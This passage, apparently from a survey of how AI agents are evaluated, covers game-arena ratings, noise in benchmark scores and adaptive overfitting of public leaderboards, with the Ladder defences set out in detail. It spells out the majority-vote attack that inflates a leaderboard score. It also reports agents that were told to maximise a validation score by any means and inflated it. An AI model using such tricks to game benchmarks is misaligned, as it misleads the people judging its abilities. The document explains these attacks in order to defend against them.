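- **Board games with nothing hidden:** chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action.
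- **Two-player games with hidden information:** poker, Bargaining, and Dark Hex, in which players cannot see each other's stones.
- **Team games:** Word Association, which resembles Codenames, and Coin Game. Copies of the same model make up each team.

Because of how the harness works, a chess rating here partly measures how well a model keeps track of the board. The harness sends the model the position, the moves so far and an instruction to play its strongest move, but no list of legal moves. If the reply is illegal or unreadable, the harness tells the model only that the move was not legal, and the model loses the game after four failed attempts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five, mostly in the second half of the game.

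The poker harness gives each model the full record of up to 100 hands against the same opponent. Unlike real poker, it also reveals both players' cards after every hand, so that the models have a better chance to learn how their opponent plays.

For the overall ranking, Plomecka and colleagues fit one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games and give each game the same total weight. Otherwise poker, with nearly 30,000 of the 147,015 matches, would count for more than three times as much as chess. The table shows the top five of the 39 models and the one in last place. Google, which runs the arena, also developed the top two models. The cost is the list price of a model's calls, averaged so that expensive games don't dominate.

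| Model | Overall rating | Chess rating | Poker rating | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1,648 | not rated | 27.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1,372 | not rated | 7.2¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1,315 | not rated | 13.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1,437 | 439 | 14.2¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1,245 | 412 | 24.8¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 450 | not rated | 0.1¢ |

The poker results stop in early October, before several of these models joined. GPT-6 Astra leads the 28 models that have a poker rating.

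Under the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon's overall lead of 63 points over Gemini 4 Argon means it should win 59% of their matches, counting draws as half a win. Its lead in chess means it should win 83% of their chess matches. Argon costs about a quarter as much per turn, so it may be the better choice when cost matters. The 5-point gap between Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error.

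A 100-hand poker match cost $35.51 on average, compared with about $3.40 for a match in the other nine games. Poker accounted for 72.5% of the $1.44 million spent on the November ranking. Running the full quota for every pair would have cost $3.81 million. These costs help explain why the scheduler stops matches whose outcome is no longer in doubt.

An overall rating can also hide large differences between games. In an earlier version of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 points apart, but Sol had won 118 of their 200 poker matches, while Opus 5 did better in nearly all the board games. Even Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, comes last of the 39 models in one of the ten games, although it costs more per turn there than any other model. The rating alone doesn't show whether it plays that game badly or fails for another reason, such as returning unusable moves.

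### When a single number misleads

The Bradley-Terry model can predict games between agents that have never met only because it assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Agents can break this assumption, as the moves in rock-paper-scissors do. Suppose A beats B in 80% of their games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If all three pairs play equally often, each agent wins half its games, so the model gives all three the same rating. It then predicts an even chance in every match, which is wrong by 30 percentage points each time. More games would shrink the margins of error without correcting these predictions, so the equal ratings would look more reliable than they are.

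In such a cycle, an agent's position also depends on who else has entered. For example, an agent with Pokémon deck type A might meet 100 opponents, of which 60 play type B, 20 play type C and 20 play type A. It can expect to win 62 games. If the numbers playing B and C are swapped, it can expect to win only 38 with the same code and deck. Teams can change the mix of decks by choosing popular ones, and one developer could do so by entering several copies of an agent.

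According to cosmiccreature, a deck built around a card called Dragapult makes up about half the field at Pokémon tournaments between people, so to do well there a player must use that deck, have a plan to beat it or be far more skilled than everyone else. To cosmiccreature's surprise, nobody succeeded with Dragapult in the first three weeks on Kaggle. The deck's record among people was a poor guide to its record among agents. Kaggle also published logs of the games, so teams could study the decks and moves of roughly the top 200 entrants and prepare against them.

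It is harder to say how often cycles occur in practice. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none in 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight models, but when they drew random samples of 1,000 games from the same data, they found about two cycles per sample. Apparent cycles in a small set of results may therefore be due to chance.

Their poker results fit a single ranking less well. GPT-5 mini finished last of ten models by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4 finished third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. The ranking counted chips, and Grok 4 won many of its chips from weak players such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. It would probably have ranked lower in a field without weak players.

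New entrants have barely changed the order of existing models in the overall Game Arena ranking. As the field grew from 23 models to 39, Plomecka and colleagues tracked 15 whose entries had not changed, and none moved more than one place relative to the others. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, at least when it averages over ten games. The finding may not apply to a contest like the Pokémon ladder, where teams could study their rivals and submit a new agent the same day.

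Ratings are less stable than the order of the models, because a rating scale has no natural zero. Game Arena's lists for single games set the lowest-rated model at 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's chess rating fell from 189 in the early 2026 list to 0 in the November list because DeepSeek V3.2, previously the lowest-rated model, was no longer listed. For OpenAI's o3, Chessdom reported an estimated chess rating of 1,686 on a human scale in August 2025, and the two later lists give 1,009 and 931. None of these changes shows that a model got worse. For the overall ranking, Plomecka and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the average rating of the 15 unchanged entries constant.

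Hosts can also include opponents of known strength. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The 62 entrants, 12 of them established bots or simple demonstration bots, all played each other six times. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra finished clearly ahead of the other models, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by people. Without the established bots, the leading model's programs would have looked like the best in the field.

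## How much of the gap between two scores is chance?

A rating built on thousands of games averages out much of the luck, but a score from one run on a few dozen tasks does not. Suppose one team in the Gemma competition solves 10 of the 58 public tasks and another solves 13. If the host ran both agents again on the same tasks, each would probably get a slightly different score. This is repeat-run noise. There is also task-sampling noise, because if the host had picked 58 other tasks of the same kind, one agent might have met more faults that it was good at fixing.

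### How big the two kinds of noise are

The standard error is the typical distance between an agent's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For an agent that solves 30% of such tasks, the standard error on 58 of them is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 58) = 0.060

As an illustration, an agent with a 30% success rate on 58 tasks has a standard error of 6 percentage points, or 3.5 tasks. The most-used public bundle for the 31B model averages about 10 of 58, or 17%, which gives a standard error of 2.9 tasks.

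Repeated runs of the same files vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. Nguyen takes this figure from two analyses that competitors posted on Kaggle, a collection of public scores by a user called dariushafshar and a write-up by Mobassir titled *Too small to see*. Nguyen recalculated the figure from 29 scores in the collection, which came from six sets of unchanged files, and got 1.56 tasks. With so few scores, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.2. All 29 scores came from the 31B model, and Nguyen found no repeated scores for the smaller E4B.

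Repeat-run noise is smaller because the tasks stay the same and the results on many of them rarely change. For example, an agent might always solve 13 of the 58 tasks, never solve 36, and solve each of the other 9 half the time. It would average 17.5 tasks, or about 30%. Only those 9 tasks can change its score, and the number it solves has a standard deviation of 1.5, the same as the number of heads in nine coin tosses.

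Another set of 58 tasks might include 10 that this agent always solves, or 16. In this example, chance in the host's choice of tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks, and repeat-run noise has one of 1.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the rule that the squares of these two add up to the square of the total. Here 1.5² + 3.2² is roughly 3.5², so the 3.5-task standard error already includes the repeat-run noise.

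### Why an unchanged agent gets different scores

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but setting it to zero does not make an agent repeatable, for reasons that include rounding in the GPU's arithmetic and the way a server groups requests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 software tasks of a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and no smaller at temperature zero.

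Two runs at temperature zero show how a tiny difference can grow. Both had to add a method to part of Django, a framework for building websites, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then the first run searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second looked at more of the surrounding code and passed.

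A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 4.4 points, or 2.6 tasks, on 58 tasks. The Gemma figure of 1.5 tasks therefore may not hold for other agents and contests. The variation depends largely on how many tasks lie near the limit of what an agent can do. Nguyen ran an unchanged E4B agent eight times on each of 128 practice tasks. It solved 83 of them in none of the eight runs, 10 in all eight and 35 in some. Across two sessions of 512 runs each, the number of successful runs changed only from 103 to 97. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model ran five times on 32 coding test cases. It always passed 15, always failed 1 and varied on the other 16.

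Those 128 tasks aren't a good test of small improvements, even though the E4B agent's results were steady. Most were too hard for it, so a slightly better version would probably fail them too. Failing a task eight times also doesn't prove that it is impossible, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

### How large a gap needs to be

When two equally good agents each run once, both scores vary, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 tasks. About 95% of such gaps are smaller than 1.96 × 2.1, or roughly 4 tasks. Equally good agents would be at least 3 tasks apart, as with scores of 10 and 13, around one time in five. Repeat-run noise alone is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 4 tasks or more.

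Even then, the result applies only to those 58 tasks. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models tested on the same tasks is about as large as that of a single score. With a standard error of 3.5 tasks, an agent would need to lead by about 7 tasks to show that it is better at this kind of task in general. A smaller gap is usually enough between two versions of one agent, because they tend to fail the same tasks.

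Two of Nguyen's 31B entries practically tied on 70 development tasks, but their Kaggle scores were 0.06 apart. That gap is about one and a half times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single scores, so it is consistent with the tie but doesn't confirm it.

### The luckiest score

A leaderboard that shows each team's best score rewards teams for submitting more often. The best of 30 independent runs of an unchanged agent is expected to be about two standard deviations above the agent's mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 tasks, an agent that averages 10 would appear on the leaderboard with about 13. At one submission a day, this takes a month. Similarly, if 30 teams each submit the same public bundle once, the luckiest team will probably score about 3 tasks above the average and may mistake its luck for skill.

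Luck alone is also enough to explain one leading entry's score in gemma-hf's contest to speed up the E4B model. In a forum thread started by SeaWolf-AI, a member of one of the teams, a commenter analyzed 71 posted runs that all used essentially the same recipe. The runs averaged 507.2 tokens per second, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The leading entry scored 510.84. Its owner had posted 15 such runs with an average of 507.1, and the best of 15 runs with that average and spread should be about 510.7.

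SeaWolf-AI's team stood at 510.58, but its five posted runs averaged 510.1, and the commenter concluded that its method really was faster. The team disagreed, because it had just made 23 runs in a row without discarding any, and they averaged 507.1. It said the five posted runs were probably a flattering selection, since teams choose which results to post. Neither side could explain why three of the five were so close together. Ranking by average would not have solved the problem, and it may reward selective reporting even more than ranking by best score does if teams can leave out their bad runs. An average works only if the host fixes the number of runs and counts them all.

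### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison compares their results task by task and leaves out the tasks on which they did equally well. This removes much of the luck of task selection, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both agents' scores.

Wang calculates the benefit of pairing for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them. Without pairing, the gap between two models must reach 11 percentage points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Either pairing or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. When entrants in a hosted competition see only total scores, only the host can make the paired comparison.

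Nguyen used pairing to compare six configurations of a 31B agent on the 70 development tasks, running each configuration once per task. They ranged from a widely used public bundle to designs in which one agent passes the work to another. Each solved between 37 and 44 tasks. All six solved 25 of the tasks and none solved another 20, so only the remaining 25 could separate them. The best configuration solved 10 tasks that the public bundle missed, and missed 3 that the public bundle solved. If each of those 13 tasks were equally likely to favour either configuration, a split at least that uneven would occur 9% of the time.

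That is weak evidence, and Nguyen had two further reasons to doubt it. This was one of five comparisons with the public bundle, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance. Nguyen had also developed the best configuration, the latest in a series, while looking at results on these same tasks. Nguyen detected no difference between any two of the six. But the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good, and it could have missed a real difference of several tasks.

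In an earlier comparison, the two-agent design beat the public bundle by three tasks on the first 30, but on the other 40, a revised version of the design solved 19 and the public bundle solved 20.

### Three changes that looked like improvements

Nguyen then made three attempts to improve the E4B agent, this time choosing changes on one set of tasks and testing them on others. Each attempt began with a screen, in which several modified agents and the unchanged one each ran twice on the same 48 tasks. The modified agent with the most solved runs went on to a confirmation test, where it and the unchanged agent each ran four times on tasks that were not in the screen.

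| What changed | Modified agents in screen | Lead in screen (points) | Chance of such a lead by luck | Tasks in confirmation | Gain in confirmation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | +6.2 | 9% | 72 | −0.35 |
| File editing | 2 | +1.0 | 59% | 128 | −0.39 |
| Extra agent step | 2 | +5.2 | 10% | 128 | +4.10 |

The fourth column gives Nguyen's later estimate of how often the best modified agent would lead by at least that much if none of the changes had any effect. Even then, the best modified agent should normally lead the unchanged one, by an average of 2.4 points if there were five modified agents and 1.2 points if there were two.

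In the first screen, all five modified agents beat the unchanged one, but these wins were not independent evidence because all five were measured against the same result, the unchanged agent's 19 solved runs out of 96. The unchanged agent solved 21 and 20 in the other two screens, so a slightly unlucky result in the first had made all five changes look better.

The first two leads vanished on the new tasks. The third change is harder to judge. The modified agent solved the task in 118 of its 512 runs and the unchanged one in 97. Noise between repeat runs is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the modified agent is very probably better on those 128 tasks. Nguyen also wanted to know whether the improvement would carry over to other software.

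The 128 tasks came from only 19 repositories, each containing the code for a software project. An agent tends to pass or fail tasks from the same repository together, so a change that suits one project can raise the agent's score on several tasks at once. Counting the tasks as 128 independent pieces of evidence would overstate how much Nguyen knew.

Nguyen's test reverses the results of whole repositories at random thousands of times and checks how often chance gives an equally convincing gain. This happened 4% of the time, above the 2.5% limit Nguyen had set. Nine repositories improved and six got worse, and most of the net gain came from three repositories that together held only 27 of the tasks. None of the three changes passed the test.

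Nguyen had fixed the rule for passing before seeing any results. Besides the 2.5% limit, it required:

- a gain of at least 3.45 points, equal to two tasks out of 58
- improvement in at least three repositories, and a gain that remained positive whichever repository Nguyen left out
- at most 20% more working time, and no increase in technical failures

Without a fixed rule, a team can find reasons to discard results it dislikes. In Nguyen's simulations, a change with no effect on any task passed less than 2% of the time. When the team could drop its worst tasks after seeing the results, it passed 32% of the time on a set of 72 tasks and 41% on a set of 200.

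A strict rule also rejects some real improvements. Nguyen estimated that the third test had only about an even chance of detecting a true gain of the required size. The simulations also suggest that the rule rarely passes a real gain confined to a few repositories. The third change may therefore be a real improvement, but confirming it would require a test on new tasks, and few suitable ones were left. Nguyen had already used 479 of the 579 usable practice tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from one repository.

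### What a reliable comparison costs

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36. These figures assume typical noise and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent.

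Kaggle's daily submission limit makes it even slower for entrants to check whether a gain is real. Nguyen estimates that confirming a gain of two tasks out of 58 would take about ten submissions of each version, or twenty days in total. A confirmation test on Nguyen's workstation took about three hours. Its repeat-run variance was roughly a seventh of that of a comparison between two single submissions. But the test used practice tasks, so it couldn't show whether the gain would appear on the hidden tasks.

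Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how unreliable a few runs can be. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that the agents had not seen, enough to make luck in the choice of test data negligible. A typical combination's scores still had a standard deviation larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages. When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

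Running an agent three times can help a company get a good program, even if the company cannot tell which agent is best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded runs that broke the rules on using the data, then used a separate set of flights to pick the best of the rest. The chosen program was reliably better than the result of a single run.

A host also has to choose between more runs and more tasks. Averaging ten runs of the example agent, which solves about 30% of 58 tasks, would reduce the standard error only from 6.0 to 5.5 points, because the luck of the task selection would remain. Running it once on 580 tasks would take the same computing time and reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, but someone would have to write and check 522 more tasks and keep them secret.

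### Publishing margins of error and ties

Hosts can at least show how uncertain a ranking is. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the smallest number of changed votes that would alter rankings based on people's choices between two answers. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, reversing three carefully chosen votes put a different model in first place. The top two models were therefore practically tied, but this does not mean that the whole ranking was noise, because random changes hardly affected the order.

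A stricter test required a lower-ranked model to overtake the one above it by enough that their 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain their true strengths, no longer overlapped. Across several sets of results, this took about 13 times as many changes on average. A host that declared a tie whenever the intervals overlapped would therefore have a more stable ranking, but fewer clear winners.

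Wang points out that one interval per entry is only a rough guide, because the uncertainty in a gap depends on which two agents are compared. It is smaller for two similar agents than for two that succeed on different tasks. Wang therefore recommends that hosts measure the noise for every pair of agents and release the results for each task. In a competition with hidden tasks, a host could do this after the deadline and replace the task names with codes, as Nguyen did for the development tasks.

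Ties can overlap, so they don't always divide a leaderboard into separate groups. With a threshold of 4 tasks, an agent that solved 8 tasks ties with one that solved 11, and the agent with 11 ties with one that solved 14, but the agent with 14 is clearly ahead of the agent with 8. A host with a single first prize still has to choose a winner, and could do so by running the tied agents again on new tasks.

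## How can repeated submissions spoil a public leaderboard?

Repeated submissions can spoil a public leaderboard because teams use each public score to decide what to submit next. After enough rounds, the public score can rise while the agent gets no better, and running the agent again on the same tasks would not reveal this. Chance is a separate problem, which affects a leaderboard even if every team submits only once.

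### Why the test set stops being a fair sample

Suppose a host picks 4,000 test questions at random, and a team writes its program without any information about them. The program's score may be higher or lower than its accuracy on all such questions, but it is unbiased, meaning that it has no tendency either way. This holds only because the program and the choice of questions are independent.

Once the team has seen a score, its next program depends on the test questions through that score. If the team keeps every change that raises the score, as Team Ash may have done in the railway example, its public score will tend to be too high. This is called adaptive overfitting, and a team can cause it unintentionally and without seeing any of the test questions.

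Picking the best of many submissions inflates a leaderboard score somewhat. A program that answers yes or no at random gets 50% right on average, and with 4,000 questions its score has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. The best of 700 such programs will probably score about 52.5%. An entrant who combines the information in all 700 scores can do far better.

### The majority-vote attack

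Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on upload competitions in which every question has two possible answers. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives code for a slightly stronger version. The entrant needs no data and no model:

1. Submit k files of random answers and note the public score of each.
2. Reverse every answer in the files that scored below 50%. A file with 49.2% of its answers right becomes a file with 50.8% right, so this step uses up no submissions.
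3. For each question, count the answers in all k files and choose the more common one.
4. Submit the resulting file.

Let n be the number of public questions. A random file's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After step 2, every file is at or above 50%, and its average lead over 50% is 0.80 standard deviations, which is the average distance of a normally distributed number from its mean. The average accuracy of the files is therefore:

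0.5 + 0.80 × 1/(2√n) = 0.5 + 0.40/√n

With 4,000 questions, this is only 50.63%, but a majority vote magnifies small advantages. For example, if three independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. With 700 files, an average of 354.4 votes on each public question are correct, 4.4 more than half. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √700/2, or 13.2, so the average is a third of a standard deviation above half. If the number of correct votes is approximately normally distributed, the majority is right about 63% of the time.

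In general, the lead is 0.80 × √(k/n) standard deviations. As long as it is small, each standard deviation adds about 0.40 to the probability of a correct majority, which gives:

public accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

The final file is still right on only 50% of the questions outside the public set, because the scores contained no information about them. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 questions, 4,000 of them public. The public score rose with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 questions stayed close to 50%. The entrant did not need to know which questions were public. Their version discards the low-scoring files instead of reversing them, so half as many files are used in the vote and the public score would reach about 59% after 700 submissions.

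A score of 63% would lead few competitions, but an entrant can also start from two good solutions. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook about a Kaggle contest on predicting hospital stays, randomly mixes two sets of predictions, patient by patient. It keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two originals, then uses for each patient the original that most of those mixtures chose. The true answers were secret, so the notebook generated plausible ones from published statistics. In this simulation, about 700 submissions lifted an entry from around 150th place into the top ten of the public leaderboard.

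### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release less information. A leaderboard shows each team's best score, so the host does not need to publish an accurate score for every submission. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, calls this the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses a fixed margin and stores the best score it has released to each team. When a new submission arrives, the host takes these steps:

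1. It calculates the public score without showing it to the team.
2. It compares this score with the team's best released score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, releases it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the host shows the old best score again.

Here is an example with a margin of 2 percentage points:

| Submission | Actual public score | Score needed for an update | Score the team sees |
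|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | above 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 73.1% | above 72% | 74% |
| 4 | 75.4% | above 76% | 74% |
| 5 | 76.9% | above 76% | 76% |

The Ladder hides the second submission's small gain, which may be luck. But it can also hide real progress. The fourth submission scored 2.3 points more than the third, yet the team sees no change because rounding had already raised the third score to 74%.

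Random files soon stop producing new scores under the Ladder because each record makes the next one less likely, so the entrant has few useful files to vote with. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder by voting only with the files that set records, but the released score stayed within the range they would expect from luck alone.

They also prove a limit on the leaderboard error, which is the largest gap, at any time in the competition, between the released best score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, the Ladder very probably keeps this error below a constant times:

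(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

If the host publishes every score, the majority-vote attack can cause an error proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Under the Ladder, the error grows only with the logarithm of k.

The exponent of one third comes from the choice of margin. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of η a team can receive at most about 1/η new scores. Everything the team learns about the test set fits in a list of which submissions produced new scores and what those scores were. The list takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits, which limits how many different programs the feedback could lead the team to submit. All of those programs will very probably have public scores within about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)) of their true accuracy.

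A larger margin reduces this error, but it adds an error of up to η because the Ladder ignores smaller improvements. The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal. Writing L for the logarithm:

η = √(L/(ηn)), so η³ = L/n and η = (L/n)^(1/3)

A host therefore needs about eight times as many questions to halve the error. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can reduce the error below a limit proportional to √(log(k)/n). If a method reached that limit, four times as many questions would be enough.

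The Ladder's guarantee is too loose to use as a margin of error in a real contest. For 4,000 questions and 700 submissions, the formula in the proof allows an error of more than 20 percentage points, whatever margin the host chooses. The formula is more useful for describing how the error grows.

Choosing the margin in advance is also difficult, so Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically. It compares a new submission with the previous best question by question and releases a score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, so the Ladder would have done little harm to honest entrants. However, the contest had shown little overfitting, so the test could not show much benefit.

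### Adding noise to the Ladder

Hardt's shifted majority attack exploits the accuracy of the scores that the Ladder releases. Suppose an entrant already knows the answers to some easy questions. The entrant first answers these wrongly and guesses at random on the rest. Each later submission corrects enough of the easy answers to clear the margin, so the host keeps releasing new scores. The entrant subtracts the known gain from each score to get the score of the random guesses.

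Hardt's randomised version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to each comparison and each released score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of questions, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight. In Hardt's simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise three times as large as the standard deviation of a random file's score removed most of the attack's effect. With 4,000 questions, that is about 2.4 percentage points, enough to swap the ranks of closely matched teams.

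Hardt also shows why it is hard to do better. An entrant can use the trick with the easy questions to turn any leaderboard with error α into a tool for measuring other averages over the hidden data. The tool can answer about 1/α such queries, each with an error of about α. If the released scores are always close to the actual ones, a majority vote over k queries can cause an error of about √(k/n). Substituting 1/α for k gives:

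α ≈ √(1/(αn)), so α ≈ 1/n^(1/3)

Therefore, no leaderboard that releases nearly exact scores can improve on the Ladder's exponent. The best methods Hardt knew of for answering queries with added noise had an error of about k^(1/4)/√n, and the same substitution gives 1/n^0.4. A leaderboard with a better rate than the Shaky Ladder's would also be a breakthrough in reusing data safely in general.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack on the Ladder and proposes a different kind of noise. The host draws a random resample of the public questions and releases the score on that resample instead of the actual public score.

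### Daily limits, rounding and private test sets

Blum and Hardt describe simpler defences that Kaggle already had: a limit on how often teams could submit, rounded scores and a private test set.

A submission limit reduces k in the formula for the attack. At five submissions a day, a team can make 300 in two months, which would raise a random guesser's public accuracy on 4,000 questions to about 59%. But the same limit protects a small test set much less. With 58 two-answer questions, 30 submissions would raise the guesser's public accuracy to just over 70%.

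An entrant can also get around a submission limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, even with the Ladder, the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy may grow in proportion to the number of accounts. DrivenData's *Code submission format* therefore allows each participant only one account, though a host still has to detect people who break the rule.

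Rounding the scores does little to prevent this attack. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001, which is too fine to hide the differences between random files, whose scores on 4,000 questions typically differ from one half by several thousandths. Even rounding to whole percentage points would not stop the attack. About 47% of the random files would show a score of exactly 50%, and the entrant could discard them and vote with the other 370 or so. The final file would then reach about 65%, slightly more than without rounding, because the discarded files carried the least information. Much coarser rounding would also hide the differences that honest teams need to see.

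A private test set is the strongest of the three defences. The majority-vote attack cannot raise a private score, because entrants receive no feedback from the private questions during the competition. Teams still use the public leaderboard to judge their progress and often to choose their final entry, so overfitting to it can lead them to choose a worse version.

The protection also depends on how the host selects the final entries. In the DrivenData forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set*, an organiser told entrants that their best-performing submission would count automatically. One entrant took this to mean the best on the private leaderboard and objected that submitting more would then raise the chance of winning. The organiser pointed to the limit of three submissions a day, which restricts the number of chances to get lucky but still gives an advantage to teams that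 use them all. The entrant proposed letting each team select a fixed number of final entries, which would remove most of that advantage.

### How far the theory reaches agents

Entrants in a code competition cannot see the tasks, so they cannot choose an answer to each one, which blocks the original attack. But hiding the tasks does not always prevent it, because Hardt also states the attack for random functions, which a program can contain. Suppose the railway company's agent only has to approve or refuse each refund claim. An entrant could submit many programs, each with a different arbitrary formula that turns the text of a claim into a number. Each program would approve the claim if the number is even and refuse it if it is odd. The final program would apply all the formulas to every claim, reverse the decisions of those that scored below half, and take a majority vote.

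This method does not work on tasks such as software repair. A random change to a calendar library almost never passes the tests, so random submissions would all score about zero and their scores would contain no useful information. A failed patch also cannot be reversed to produce a working one.

Many tasks lie between these extremes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study tests whose questions have m possible answers. With k submissions on n questions, their attack raises the score by an amount proportional to (1/m) × √(k/n), so going from two answers to ten makes it roughly five times weaker. They also prove that when m is very large, no attack can gain more than about k/n, apart from logarithmic factors, or roughly one extra question per submission. That limit would allow only a small bias on 4,000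 questions but a large one on 58 tasks.

An entrant with two competent agents can avoid having to choose answers. Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated this in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, using pairs of language models on four existing benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that used a random rule to decide which of the two models answered each question. The final router took a majority vote over the rules that had done well.

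In one version of the experiment, the leaderboard released a score only when a router set a new overall record. On average, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials, with rates from 0.8% to 76% across the benchmarks. In the other version, the leaderboard also published a router's scores by category, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well in every category and better in at least one. The average rate rose to 95.2%. No final router came first on the fresh questions in any trial.

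The Ladder protects a leaderboard by giving feedback only when a submission sets a record, and by making records rare. With several categories, a submission can set a record in more ways, so many more submissions earn feedback. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on one benchmark, the rate of false winners was 8.4% with overall scores and 66.8% with category scores.

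These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three. At five submissions a day, the first would take more than a year and the others about 18 years, so an ordinary daily limit would stop them. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem.

Teams that build agents are more likely to overfit by choosing among variants. Suppose a change to the railway agent alters its result on 6 of the 60 public claims, and each altered result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the change doesn't help on average. If the team keeps such changes only when the public score rises, it gains an average of 0.94 public claims, or 1.6 percentage points, for each one it tries, and nothing on the private claims. The gains shrink as the public score rises, since fewer claims remain for a lucky change to fix.

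Choosing by score can still be worthwhile when the variants really differ. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, collected eight attempts by each AI agent at each task. Picking the attempt that scored best on development cases raised the score on hidden cases by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested AI agents that repeatedly trained models and checked them on a validation set, which served as the public test set. On all eight datasets, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on fresh data over up to several hundred rounds. When the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, their final models were at least as good as when they saw the full scores.

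Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods are too simple to hold much information about particular test examples. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent could roughly match a model's performance from a description of at most 32 tokens. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A fresh agent given only a short description of the method could not reproduce the inflated score in any of these 38 cases.

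Sculley and colleagues likewise consider leaked test data a bigger problem than overfitting, partly because *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle contests. But the validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' experiments held at least 5,000 examples, far more than most contests for agents can provide. For 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven new records, their formula guarantees an error below 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. With the Gemma competition's 58 public tasks, those limits rise to 22 and 44 points. These limits are too loose to show whether a team's public score is inflated, so the team would have to test its agent on fresh tasks to find out.

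## Does a high public rank predict a high rank on hidden tests?

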